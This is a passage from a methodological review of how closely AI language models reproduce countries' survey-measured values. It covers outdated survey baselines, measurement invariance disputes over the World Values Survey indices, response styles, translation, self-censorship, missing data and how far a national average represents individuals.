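Daryani and colleagues asked four models to estimate the distribution of answers to each question in a country, and averaged ten attempts. The prompt named no country, only the country, or the country and the year of a survey. The first four columns of results below come from prompts that named only the country, and the two lag columns cover the 36 countries that weren't stable. The last column gives the median for the ten directional countries, from prompts that also named the year.

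| Model | Average distance from latest survey | Latest survey is the closest | Average lag, years | Median lag, years | Share of change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 56% | 4.5 | 0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 | 6 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 58% | 4.7 | 0 | 68% |

The models placed countries fairly accurately. Without a country name, they were 0.49 to 0.62 from the survey position, and naming the country cut that error by more than half. Sampling error explains little of the rest, since it would put a perfect model only about 0.025 away. The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst-placed countries and territories were in East and Southeast Asia.

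The lag is the number of years between a country's latest survey and the survey closest to the model's answer. It is harder to interpret than the distance because it can't be negative. A model whose answer is slightly off in a random direction will sometimes be closest to an older survey but never to a future one, so random error alone produces a positive average lag. This is why Gemini and Qwen have average lags of more than four years but medians of zero.

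Picking one of each country's surveys at random would select the latest one 30 percent of the time and give an average lag of 1.2 surveys. Claude's average lag was 0.97 surveys, with a 95 percent interval from 0.69 to 1.25, which is not clearly better than chance. Its average distance was 0.180 from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before, which is practically the same. Gemini did better than chance, with an average lag of 0.67 surveys. The figures of 4.5 to 7 years therefore probably overstate how outdated the models are relative to the surveys. But the lag is measured from the last survey rather than from 2026, so a model that really is five years behind a 2018 survey describes the country as it was in 2013.

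Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with people's answers to 75 questions asked in waves 5, 6 and 7, and found the best match with wave 7. This seems to contradict the results above. But they tested only countries whose answers the models already matched about as well as the world average did. They seem to have chosen these countries using wave 7 results, which could favour that wave. They suggest that the match comes from recent web text and the views of the people who rate models' answers during training, but they didn't test this.

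Saha and colleagues tested six models, judging each question separately, and found that the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48 percent of cases when the prompt gave no year. The latest wave can fit best on average without being the closest for most countries or questions, so the findings are compatible. Both patterns appear in Daryani and colleagues' data.

ChronoCulture also shows that the models' estimates for a country barely change with the year. For pairs with a change of more than 0.03, Saha and colleagues asked for separate estimates for the older and the newer year. In 80 to 87 percent of cases, both estimates were closer to the same year's real answers, and in only 9 to 15 percent was each estimate closest to its own year's. Naming the year improved estimates about as often as it worsened them, although naming the older year helped on average where attitudes had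 changed most. The analysis left out the quarter of question–country combinations that each model knew least about, so the weak results aren't simply due to ignorance of the country.

Daryani and colleagues found the same inertia in where models placed countries on the map. Naming the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01. The models reproduced only about half to two thirds of the movement in the ten countries that moved in one direction, yet moved the four stable countries more than the surveys did. Only Gemini's answers showed consistent signs of reflecting when countries had changed, rather than just the general direction. In only four of the 24 attempts to reproduce the six reversals did a model turn sharply at the right time and show at least half of the real movement.

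### Is the model wrong, or has the country moved?

If a model's answers differ from an old survey, the model may be wrong about the country, or the country may have changed since the interviews, but the score is the same either way. The Greek question on military government shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in spring 2025 one model estimates that 6 percent of Greeks approve of military government and another estimates 13 percent.

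Against the 2017 survey, the first model is off by 0.2 points, while the second is off by 7.2 and seems to portray Greeks as too authoritarian. Against the 2025 survey, the first is off by 8.5 points and the second by 1.5. The ranking reverses, although neither model has changed its answer. The survey result changed by 8.7 points between 2017 and 2025. With an effective sample of 800 in each survey, the margin of error for that change is about 2.9 points, so sampling error can't explain the reversal.

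A researcher with only the 2017 survey could not have known this. A straight line between the two surveys rises by about 1.1 points a year and gives roughly 10 percent for 2021. Extending the line beyond 2025 is much riskier. The increase could stop or reverse, as trust in the EU apparently did after the crisis, and for half of the countries in Daryani and colleagues' paper, even the past trend is unclear.

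The direction of a model's error is an unreliable clue to whether the survey or the model is out of date. Most countries in their study moved towards secular and self-expression values. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, as an up-to-date model would if scored against an ageing survey. But Claude, GPT and Gemini also placed them slightly too close to the traditional end, as an outdated model would. A general bias in the model could also produce either error.

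Models respond too weakly to the year in a question for asking about the survey year to ensure that their answers refer to the same date as the survey. A mismatch between the two may still mean that the model is describing a different time.

It is possible to limit how much the age of a baseline can matter. For any model distribution *P*, and old and new survey distributions $G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$, the Wasserstein distance obeys

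$$\left|W(P, G_{\text{old}}) - W(P, G_{\text{new}})\right| \le W(G_{\text{old}}, G_{\text{new}})$$

Using an old survey changes the score on a question by no more than the population's answers have moved since, so a shift of 0.03 changes the score by at most 0.03. For Bangladesh's answers on army rule, the limit is 0.25, more than twice the gap between the best- and worst-matched countries in Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1. Their scores average over many questions, so one question whose answers change quickly has little effect, but a score based mainly on questions about democracy or trust in institutions could be substantially wrong.

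### When will newer data arrive?

Wave 8 of the WVS should replace many of the old figures. It began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand. A year later, the World Values Survey (2025) listed 17 more countries and territories where interviews were under way or about to start, among them Japan, Egypt, Nigeria and the United States. It planned to cover more than 80 countries between 2024 and 2026.

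That schedule may slip. In *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the final report on a grant awarded in 2022, Alexander expects the wave to finish by the end of 2028. In South Africa, the subject of the grant, interviewers spoke to 4,000 people in seven languages between October and December 2024, and the team has passed the data to the WVS. World Values Survey Indonesia has also carried out its survey.

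Data collection is later in Europe, where the European Values Study (2023) agreed with the WVS to carry it out jointly in 2026. According to its *Survey 2026*, the first country started in December 2025 and the others were to follow during 2026. The next British survey is also due in 2026.

The international data from wave 8 of the World Values Survey are not yet public. In April 2026, the survey's website listed data files only for waves 1 to 7, and its news page showed no release by June. Saha and colleagues still described wave 8 as unreleased in October. The researchers who run the national surveys get early access and may publish their own results, as diaNEOsis did for Greece. Everyone else still has to score models against answers from 2017 to 2023.

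The new wave will not update every question. According to *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*, a call for proposals from the International Political Science Association, it would repeat about 60 percent of the questionnaire, or some 150 items. For questions that the WVS drops, wave 7 will remain the latest baseline.

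## Do the questions measure the same thing in every country?

Two people with the same view can give different answers because they understand the question or use its answer scale differently. These differences largely cancel out in a national average if they are random. If most people in a country share them, they shift the average, and neither a larger sample nor a newer survey will correct it. A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group. Anyone who concludes that a model's values are closer to Americans' than to Egyptians' is assuming that the survey questions have this property.

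### Equal values, unequal averages

Researchers test this assumption with a factor model, which treats each answer as partly the result of an underlying value that nobody can observe directly. For person *i* in country *j*, the answer to one question is

$$y_{ij} = \nu_j + \lambda_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *f* is the value, for example how strongly someone favours personal choice in family and sexual matters. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept $\nu$ is the expected answer when the value is zero, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else specific to that person.

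*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) sets out three increasingly strict levels of invariance for the equation linking people's answers to the value being measured. Configural invariance requires only that the same questions reflect the same value in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of the value has the same effect on answers everywhere. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and equal average answers mean equal values only if it holds.

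The table shows what can go wrong in three invented countries whose people hold exactly the same values.

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average answer if the average value is 4 | Average answer if the average value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

Country B always appears one point more permissive than Country A, though it isn't. A researcher could still compare how much A and B change over time, because the same change in values shifts answers equally in both (their loadings are equal). In Country C, that change shifts answers only half as much, so even its trends can't be compared with those in A and B.

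Researchers test this by fitting the model to several questions in all countries at once. They then set the loadings, and next the intercepts, to be equal across countries, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the fit is good. By a widely used rule, the stricter level fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and a separate measure of misfit clearly rises.

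The test needs several questions about the same value. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) points out that with only one question, researchers have to assume that it measures the same thing in every country. This matters for the scores of Durmus and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, which compare answers one question at a time.

### The dispute over the WVS value indices

Most of the argument is about the index of emancipative values, Welzel's successor to the survival versus self-expression axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map. It combines twelve WVS items in four groups: autonomy (which qualities children should learn), choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable), equality between men and women, and voice (whether people should have more say in government and at work). Several of these items, including abortion, homosexuality and free speech, also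 help place countries on the map.

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the map's axes and Welzel's newer indices on data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the indices were mostly not comparable outside a small group of rich Western societies. But their evidence on emancipative values was thin, because the test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them with just one country each.

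Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones and found that the index failed even configural invariance. In the 2010–2014 wave, every zone had at least one item with a weak, insignificant or negative loading. Some items fitted so badly that the model produced no result until he removed them. He dropped the item on the priority of free speech in five zones, and the item on whether men should have first claim to scarce jobs in three zones that Welzel counts as Western.

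Part of this failure may be technical. The autonomy and voice items ask people to pick a few qualities or goals from a list, so choosing one leaves fewer picks for the others, and ordinary factor analysis handles such answers badly. But the equality items, which use an agree–disagree scale, also failed.

Only the choice items had strong loadings in every country. According to Sokolov's supplement, their CFI was 1.000 at the configural level, 0.911 with equal loadings and 0.557 with equal intercepts. The perfect configural fit means little, because a model with one value and three questions fits any data perfectly. The drops of 0.089 and 0.354 far exceed the limit of 0.01.

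Sokolov then tried a more lenient test, which allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. For the ten zones, 95 percent of the differences should be within about 0.2 of zero, and the choice items passed. They also passed across countries in four of six waves, with somewhat wider limits. The fit was poor in the fourth wave and borderline in the sixth, but it improved when he removed a few Muslim-majority countries, such as Pakistan and Jordan. In most of these, answers about homosexuality were only weakly related to answers about divorce and abortion.

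The adjustment noticeably changes the ranking of countries, even on the choice items, which are the most comparable across countries of any in the index. In three of the four most recent waves he examined, the raw national averages for these items correlated with the adjusted ones at 0.905 to 0.935. In the fourth, the correlation was only 0.817. If the adjusted figures are right, a model that reproduced every country's true position would reach only these correlations with the raw averages. This limit is in addition to the noise ceiling, which accounts only for random error.

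#### The case for looking outside the survey

In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, a reply to Alemán and Woods, Welzel and Inglehart (2015, in print 2016) rejected the whole test. They argued that culture exists at the level of societies, so a pattern among national averages can be real even if the same items hardly correlate among individuals. They also rejected the factor model's assumption that the index is reflective, meaning that a hidden value causes the answers. In their view the index is formative, meaning that it adds up different aspects of emancipation, much as a decathlon score adds up results from events that need not correlate.

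Their main evidence is that the index correlates with facts from outside the survey. Sokolov reports their estimate that it explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation across about 100 countries in dozens of indicators of economic development, cultural history and institutional performance. An index that measured only error would be unlikely to explain this much.

Sokolov replied that averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. A bad translation or a national habit of answering shifts answers across a whole country, so it stays in that country's average. An error that shifts several items in the same direction also makes them correlate more strongly across countries, which could explain part of the pattern among national averages. The one effect he measured on real data was modest. After he adjusted the national averages for pro-choice values, their correlation with willingness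 to fight for one's country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44.

In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) objected to adding the answers into one score. If tolerance of homosexuality can make up for little emphasis on children's independence, a score of 0.5 could mean a lot of one or a moderate amount of both. He also recalled a dispute in which Bomhoff and Gu argued in 2012 that the self-expression index was inconsistent in East Asia. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, four of the five places that the models placed least accurately on the map were in East and Southeast Asia, so some of the apparent model error may come from the map.

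#### An artefact of the answer scale?

A second round of the dispute began when Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argued that the test often fails for reasons of arithmetic. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest point on a scale, the answers hardly vary and can't correlate strongly with anything. For two yes-or-no questions with shares *p* and *q* of people who say yes, where *p* is the smaller share, the highest possible correlation is

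$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

Suppose that 5 percent of a country's people accept homosexuality and 50 percent accept divorce. The correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. In a country where half the people accept each, it could reach 1. The factor loadings would then differ between the two countries even though people in both understood the questions in the same way.

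Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories can recover strong relationships in such cases. Sokolov's zone-by-zone analysis used a method of this type, and the index still failed. Meuleman and colleagues also found too little theoretical support for calling the index formative. Their most important objection is that the index's correlation with outside facts can be trusted only if the index is already comparable across countries. For example, if people in poorer countries agree more readily with whatever an interviewer reads, an index that gives higher scores for disagreement will correlate with national income even if values don't.

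*Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) replied with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that differing averages on a closed scale produce non-invariance. The arithmetic is correct, so a failed invariance test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. But the proof doesn't make the averages comparable, because an intercept may still have shifted, whether or not the test can detect it.

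#### What this means for each kind of score

An index's close link with wealth and institutions best supports its use in scores that correlate a model's values with the index across many countries. These scores depend on the broad order of countries, and an index must get much of that order right to track wealth and institutions so closely. The link is far weaker evidence that the index places each individual country correctly. If an index explains 70 percent of the variation in an outside measure, a country's value on that measure still typically differs from the value the index predicts by about 0.55 standard deviations. Not all of that difference is error in the index, but the correlation doesn't rule out such error.

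Distances on the Inglehart-Welzel map need scalar invariance because they compare score levels. The evidence can support the claim that GPT-4o's default answers are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, a difference of 3.9 map units in Tao and colleagues' study. But a difference of 0.01 units is too small to support ranking Finland above Andorra.

Scores that compare the answers to each question separately avoid the dispute over indices, since they don't assume that the questions belong together. Differences in intercepts can still affect these scores, and nobody can detect those differences with only one question.

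Whether invariance is needed also depends on the purpose of the score. If the task is to predict how Jordanians will answer a survey, the model should predict Jordanian habits of answering too, so invariance is unnecessary. It is necessary when a researcher interprets the score as closeness in values or compares it with another country's score. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* (Oberski, 2014) offers a practical way to decide whether a failed invariance test matters, by estimating how much the result of interest would change if a given loading or intercept could differ between groups. Alignment researchers could use this method wherever several questions measure one value.

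### Schwartz's questionnaire in the ESS

The ESS has a better-tested instrument. Through its eleventh round, it included 21 short portraits of people, based on Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, and asked respondents to rate on a six-point scale how much each person was like them. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report that earlier tests could separate only seven distinct values, because some neighbouring pairs merged. These seven had equal loadings across countries but not equal intercepts. Researchers can therefore compare how a value relates to age or voting in different countries, but comparisons of national averages remain doubtful.

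Zercher and colleagues examined one value, universalism, which covers equal treatment, listening to people who are different, and care for nature. They used 90 national surveys, from six rounds in 15 countries, with answers from 173,071 people. Averages could be compared for 37 of the surveys under the strict test and 73 under the lenient one. The other 17 failed both tests, even though all the surveys were European, used only three questions to measure universalism, and came from one of the most careful survey programmes.

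In the slides *Comparability of Formative Measures*, Sokolov (2021) reports that WVS questions about liberal ideas of democracy came close to metric invariance across countries, while those about authoritarian ideas failed at the configural level. A baseline built from this block of democracy questions may therefore be sound for some items but not others.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the ESS instead of the WVS, comparing ten models with 50,116 respondents from the 2023–24 round. It cited the WVS's invariance problems as one of the debates that matter for alignment research. Its score takes the difference between a person's answer and the model's, divides it by the number of options and subtracts the result from 1. The score therefore uses the raw level of each answer, the aspect for which the ESS portraits have the weakest support.

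GESIS recommends a correction for this questionnaire that removes differences in how people use the scale. It subtracts each person's average over all the portraits from their score for each value. Suppose a model rates four portraits 6, 5, 5 and 4, and a respondent rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2. After the correction, both have 1, 0, 0 and −1, so their priorities are identical. Wightman and colleagues' formula would give the model a score of only 0.67 on the raw answers. But the correction also removes any real difference in how much people care about all the values together.

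Future rounds of the ESS will need new tests of invariance, because the twelfth round (2025–26) introduced a new set of 20 portraits as the survey moved from interviews to self-completed questionnaires. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, warn that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay much the same, but they wrote before there were data to check this or to test invariance.

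### Agreeing, choosing extremes and comparing oneself with others

One common reason for unequal intercepts is response style, a habit of using the answer scale in a certain way whatever the question. Some people, for example, tend to agree with any statement. A questionnaire can offset this by wording half of its statements in the opposite direction, but the three equality items in Welzel's index all express the traditional view, such as that men make better political leaders. A population that agrees readily will therefore look less egalitarian than it is.

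Some people tend to choose answers at the ends of a scale, and others choose the middle. Sokolov gives the example of two countries that approve of something equally. If nearly everyone in one chooses "strongly agree" and nearly everyone in the other chooses "agree", their averages on a four-point scale will differ by almost a full point.

A milder case shows how this affects alignment scores. In one country, 70 percent of respondents strongly agree and 30 percent agree, and in another the shares are reversed. A model that matches the first country exactly scores 0.66 against the second by Durmus and colleagues' formula, and 0.87 by Liu and colleagues'. If the researcher merges the two options into a single "agree", the model scores 1 against both countries. Merging loses information about the strength of opinion, but comparing scores before and after is an easy way to check whether a low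 score comes from extreme answering.

Measured effects tend to be smaller than these examples. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. American students used the ends of the scales more, and Japanese and Taiwanese students used the midpoint more, but the differences were generally small and didn't change how the groups' averages compared. *Response Styles in Marketing Research* (Baumgartner and Steenkamp, 2001) studied consumers in 11 European Union countries and attributed an average of about 8 percent of the variation in scale scores to response styles, and much more for some scales. Neither study covers the countries in Africa and the Middle East where many models score worst.

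Another problem is that people judge themselves against those around them. Someone who prays once a week may feel devout in Stockholm and lax in Amman. Heine, Lehman and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in 2002, in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but comparisons of questionnaire averages didn't show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries.

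The experts could have been repeating a stereotype, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. The other two results don't depend on it.

A small extension of the factor model shows what the effect does to national averages. If people subtract a share *r* of their country's average value before they answer, the average answer becomes

$$\bar y_j = \nu + \lambda\,(1-r)\,\bar f_j$$

If *r* is 0.5, the survey shows only half of the real difference between countries, so a model that estimated the full difference would seem to exaggerate it. *r* is unknown for most survey questions, but it is probably larger for self-descriptions, such as the ESS portraits, than for facts, such as whether someone has signed a petition.

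### Translation

The latest WVS wave used more than 50 translations, according to Liu and colleagues. When a country has asked a question before, the WVS reuses the old translation. This protects comparisons over time, since a new wording could look like a change in values, but it also preserves any mistakes in the old translation.

Even a correctly translated question can also be understood differently across countries. The standard WVS question on trust, one of the ten items behind the map, asks whether "most people" can be trusted. In 2011, Delhey, Newton and Welzel used data from 51 countries to find out whom respondents had in mind (*How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*). In 41 countries, the phrase mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle. It covered a much narrower range of people in Confucian countries and a wider range in rich ones, and some countries' trust rankings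 changed dramatically after the researchers adjusted for this. Welzel's involvement is notable given his position in the dispute over invariance.

The ESS does more than most programmes to find such problems in advance. Translators of its new portraits had notes on the intended meaning of each item, and an outside company checked the translations. Some difficulties have no good solution. Sommer and colleagues report that most ESS languages lack a neutral equivalent of the English singular "they", so the French version refers to "la personne" as "elle", or "she".

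In interviews with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. The ESS added the word "now" to the introduction. Another comment was that the item about a strong state didn't make clear which state it meant. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are.

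Translation effects are hard to estimate because researchers seldom field two translations in the same language side by side in one country. In Finland, the EVS and ESS questions on religious belonging gave results 26 points apart, which suggests that a small change in wording can have a large effect. A translator could easily make such a change by accident.

### Answers people may be afraid to give

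In an authoritarian state, respondents may suspect that the interviewer reports to the government. Researchers can estimate how many people hide their views with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups and show one group a list of, say, four harmless statements. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". People report only how many statements apply to them, not which ones. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who hold the sensitive view:

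$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{long list}} - \bar y_{\text{short list}}$$

If the averages are 2.75 and 2.10, the estimate is 65 percent.

Two such studies in China found large gaps. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used four list experiments in an online survey and found that support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reported that more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 percent in list experiments. It treats even the lower figures as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list either.

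These numbers call for caution, partly because list experiments are imprecise. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. A longer list can also lead careless respondents to undercount, which lowers the estimate even if nobody is hiding anything. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues raised this concern about their own experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia. The Chinese results are also large compared with those of other list experiments. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, a 2020 review by Blair, Coppock and Moor of 30 years of list experiments on many topics, found that the bias was typically below 10 points.

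If the gap in China is real, a model that matches people's private views could score considerably lower than one that matches their survey answers. Suppose that 90 percent of respondents tell an interviewer that they trust the government, but only 65 percent do. By Durmus and colleagues' formula, a model that gave the 65 percent figure would score 0.74 on this question, while one that gave the 90 percent figure would score 1. Researchers would then have to state whether they want models to match what people think or what they tell interviewers.

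These experiments concern support for the regime, and their results don't apply to every survey question. None of the ten items on the Inglehart-Welzel map is about the ruling party. The items on petitions and respect for authority come closest, and there is no comparable estimate for either.

Pressure from neighbours and family can have a similar effect on moral questions. Sokolov suggests that some respondents in Muslim-majority countries privately accept homosexuality but answer that it is never justifiable. He thinks this hardly distorts the national average, because tolerance there really is low. That reasoning is partly circular, since the evidence for low tolerance comes largely from people's answers to such questions. His argument still sets a rough limit on the distortion. If 5 percent of the population answered 1 when their true answer was 6, the average would be too low by only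 0.25 points on the ten-point scale.

### Questions that nobody asked or answered

Some national teams leave out questions that are illegal or too sensitive to ask, and some respondents decline to answer. Researchers then have to drop the country, drop the question or work with incomplete data.

Nguyen and Ahmad included only countries with complete data on all ten map items, which left them with 88, compared with 107 in Tao and colleagues' study. They attribute the difference mainly to missing items in several European countries. In the WVS files for 1999 to 2023, Daryani and colleagues instead found gaps concentrated in political and moral questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

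A model's average score can change even when its answers don't, depending on which countries are missing. GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries was 2.42 when the prompt named no country. If the 19 missing countries were conservative ones at an average distance of 3.5, removing them would lower the average to 2.19. If they were European countries at an average distance of 1.0, removing them would raise it to 2.73.

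To avoid selecting countries in this way, Daryani and colleagues kept countries with missing data and dropped only the affected items. They used an item for a country if more than half of the respondents had answered it in every wave, which left nine of the 40 countries with a reduced set. Dropping an item can change a country's position. For example, if its standardised scores on the five items of one axis are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, its position on that axis is 0.5. Without the last item it is 0.7, a shift half as large as the average country's distance from the centre of their map. Daryani and colleagues scored the models on the same items as each country, so each comparison is fair, but the positions of the nine countries don't mean quite the same as those of the other 31.

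People who skip a question can bias the result even when the question is kept. Suppose that 20 percent of respondents don't answer whether they trust the army. Among those who answer, 10 percent distrust it, but 40 percent of those who skipped the question would have said they did too. The survey result is then 10 percent instead of the true 16 percent. Calculating a score from only the valid answers amounts to assuming that the people who skipped the question would have answered like everyone else. The rate of missing answers on each question is easy to calculate from most survey files and gives a first indication of where this could matter.

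AI models also fail to answer some of the questions that people skip. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions because not every model would answer them, and four of the eight were among the questions people skipped most. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the map because, whatever the prompt, it refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable.

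## Can one national average stand for a country?

Most alignment scores reduce each country to one set of figures, and many to a single average. Even if everyone understood the questions the same way and answered truthfully, an average would describe only the middle of a range of opinions. This matters more when the differences between people in the same country are large compared with the differences between countries.

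Researchers measure this as the share of variance that lies between countries. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the national averages and $\sigma_W^2$ the typical variance among people in the same country, then

$$\text{between-country share} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

A share of 0 means all countries have the same average, and a share of 1 means people differ only if they live in different countries.

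Czolgowski and Iyasele's average scores for the importance of God, quoted earlier, are 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, which gives a variance of 3.1 between the countries. The standard deviations are about 2.5, 3.3 and 3.4, which give a mean variance of 9.6 within the countries, so the between-country share is 25 percent. The American and Chinese averages are far apart, yet three quarters of the variation is among people who live in the same country.

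A survey can measure a national average precisely even when opinions vary widely. With an effective sample of 667, the margin of error for the American average is only 0.26 points. But using that average to guess a particular American's answer would typically miss by 3.4 points, and more interviews wouldn't reduce that error. Knowing a person's country improves such guesses only a little. Across the three countries, the typical error is 3.6 points if the guess is always the overall average and 3.1 if it is the national one. In general, knowing the country multiplies the typical error by the square root of one minus the between-country share of the variance, so when that share is 20 percent, the error falls by only 11 percent.

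### How much people in one country differ

The most cited estimate comes from Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* They pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one, and compared 32 countries and regions on his four original dimensions. Country accounted for about 16 to 21 percent of the variance, and the rest was within countries. They also cite much lower country shares for individual answers. Hofstede reported 4.2 percent, and Gerhart and Fang's later re-analysis of his data found 1 to 7 percent.

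If two countries have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a between-country share of 20 percent puts their averages one standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would score above a randomly chosen person from the other about 76 percent of the time. With Hofstede's between-country share of 4.2 percent, this would happen only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two averages were equal.

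The figure of 80 percent describes differences between sample averages, though many readers think it describes differences between individuals. Taras and colleagues had only the average of each sample, and averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. Suppose that country accounts for 5 percent of the variance in individual answers. If every study had drawn 100 people at random from a country's whole population, samples from the same country would have had similar averages, and country would have accounted for about 84 percent of the variance among the averages. The actual share was about 20 percent, so samples from the same country must have differed systematically.

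Occupation is one likely reason. Differences among seven occupational groups, including workers, top managers and students, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, more than twice as much as country did. The studies also came from different decades and used eight different instruments, although Taras and colleagues put the scores on a common scale. Their result is therefore a strong reason not to compare students in one country with managers in another, but weaker evidence of how much ordinary citizens disagree.

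They conclude that profession, social class and political freedom may define cultures better than borders do. On individualism, their best statistical grouping had only four classes, divided mainly by personal and national wealth. But national wealth and political freedom are features of countries, so their success partly reflects differences between countries. The analysis also merged some countries, including the Arab states and the Scandinavian ones, which hid any differences within each merged group.

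*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed individual answers from a total of 169,214 respondents in three sets of data: Schwartz's survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, his shorter questionnaire in 19 European countries, and the WVS in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high priority to values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a culture shared within a country and distinct from that of other countries.

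Fischer and Schwartz also report ruling out response styles and the reference-group effect as explanations for this agreement.

### The case for nations

Other researchers see no problem with a small between-country share of the variation. In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to study. They describe a national culture as a gravitational field that pulls people towards a common centre without making them identical. When they averaged WVS answers by town or region, most of the remaining variation was between nations. Groups within five large countries also clustered by nation, and ethnicity, language, religion and social background explained little beyond what nation already explained. Minkov and Hofstede had made a similar argument in 2012, after finding that regions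 mostly clustered with others in the same country.

These results are compatible with large differences between individuals. Let $\sigma_C^2$ be the variance between countries, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between regions of the same country, and $\sigma_I^2$ the variance between people in the same region. If researchers average the answers of *n* people in each region, the country share becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_I^2/n}$$

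Suppose the variance is 10 between countries, 2 between regions within a country and 88 between individuals within a region. Country then accounts for 10 percent of the variation among individuals. It accounts for 78 percent of the variation among regional averages of 100 people each, because averaging reduces the individual variance from 88 to 0.88. The WVS can therefore support both Fischer and Schwartz, who examine how much individuals differ, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who examine how much communities differ.

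The disagreement is over what averaging removes. Akaliyski and colleagues call it a "miracle of aggregation" because it cancels random noise and arbitrary variation. Some individual differences are noise, such as those caused by a careless answer or a bad mood. But averaging removes real disagreement too, such as that between convinced opponents and supporters of abortion. Sokolov's objection to national averages also applies to the clustering of regions by country, because an error shared by a whole country could make its regions look alike even if their values differ.

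Two further projects measured the distances between groups. In 2020, Muthukrishna and co-workers adapted an index from population genetics to measure the cultural distance between countries with WVS data. The index is again a between-group share of variation. For a yes-or-no question, two equally weighted countries with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ answering yes, and an average share of $\bar p$, it is

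$$\frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

If 60 percent say yes in one country and 40 percent in the other, the index is 0.04. This means that 96 percent of the variation lies within the two countries, even though a 20-point gap would look large on a chart.

In 2021, White and colleagues applied the same index to religious groups and found that people of the same religion tend to resemble each other even across borders, although country predicted people's answers better than religion did. These results support the view that nations matter, but they also mean a national average can hide groups that have more in common with people abroad than with their compatriots.

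Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, trace such disputes to two research traditions with different goals, one comparing societies and the other studying how culture shapes individual minds. Alignment research tends to mix the two. A distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map compares a model with a society, and a national average is a reasonable summary of a society. But the claim that a model serves Jordanian users badly is about individuals, and the average is much less informative about them.

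### Country and social background in Europe

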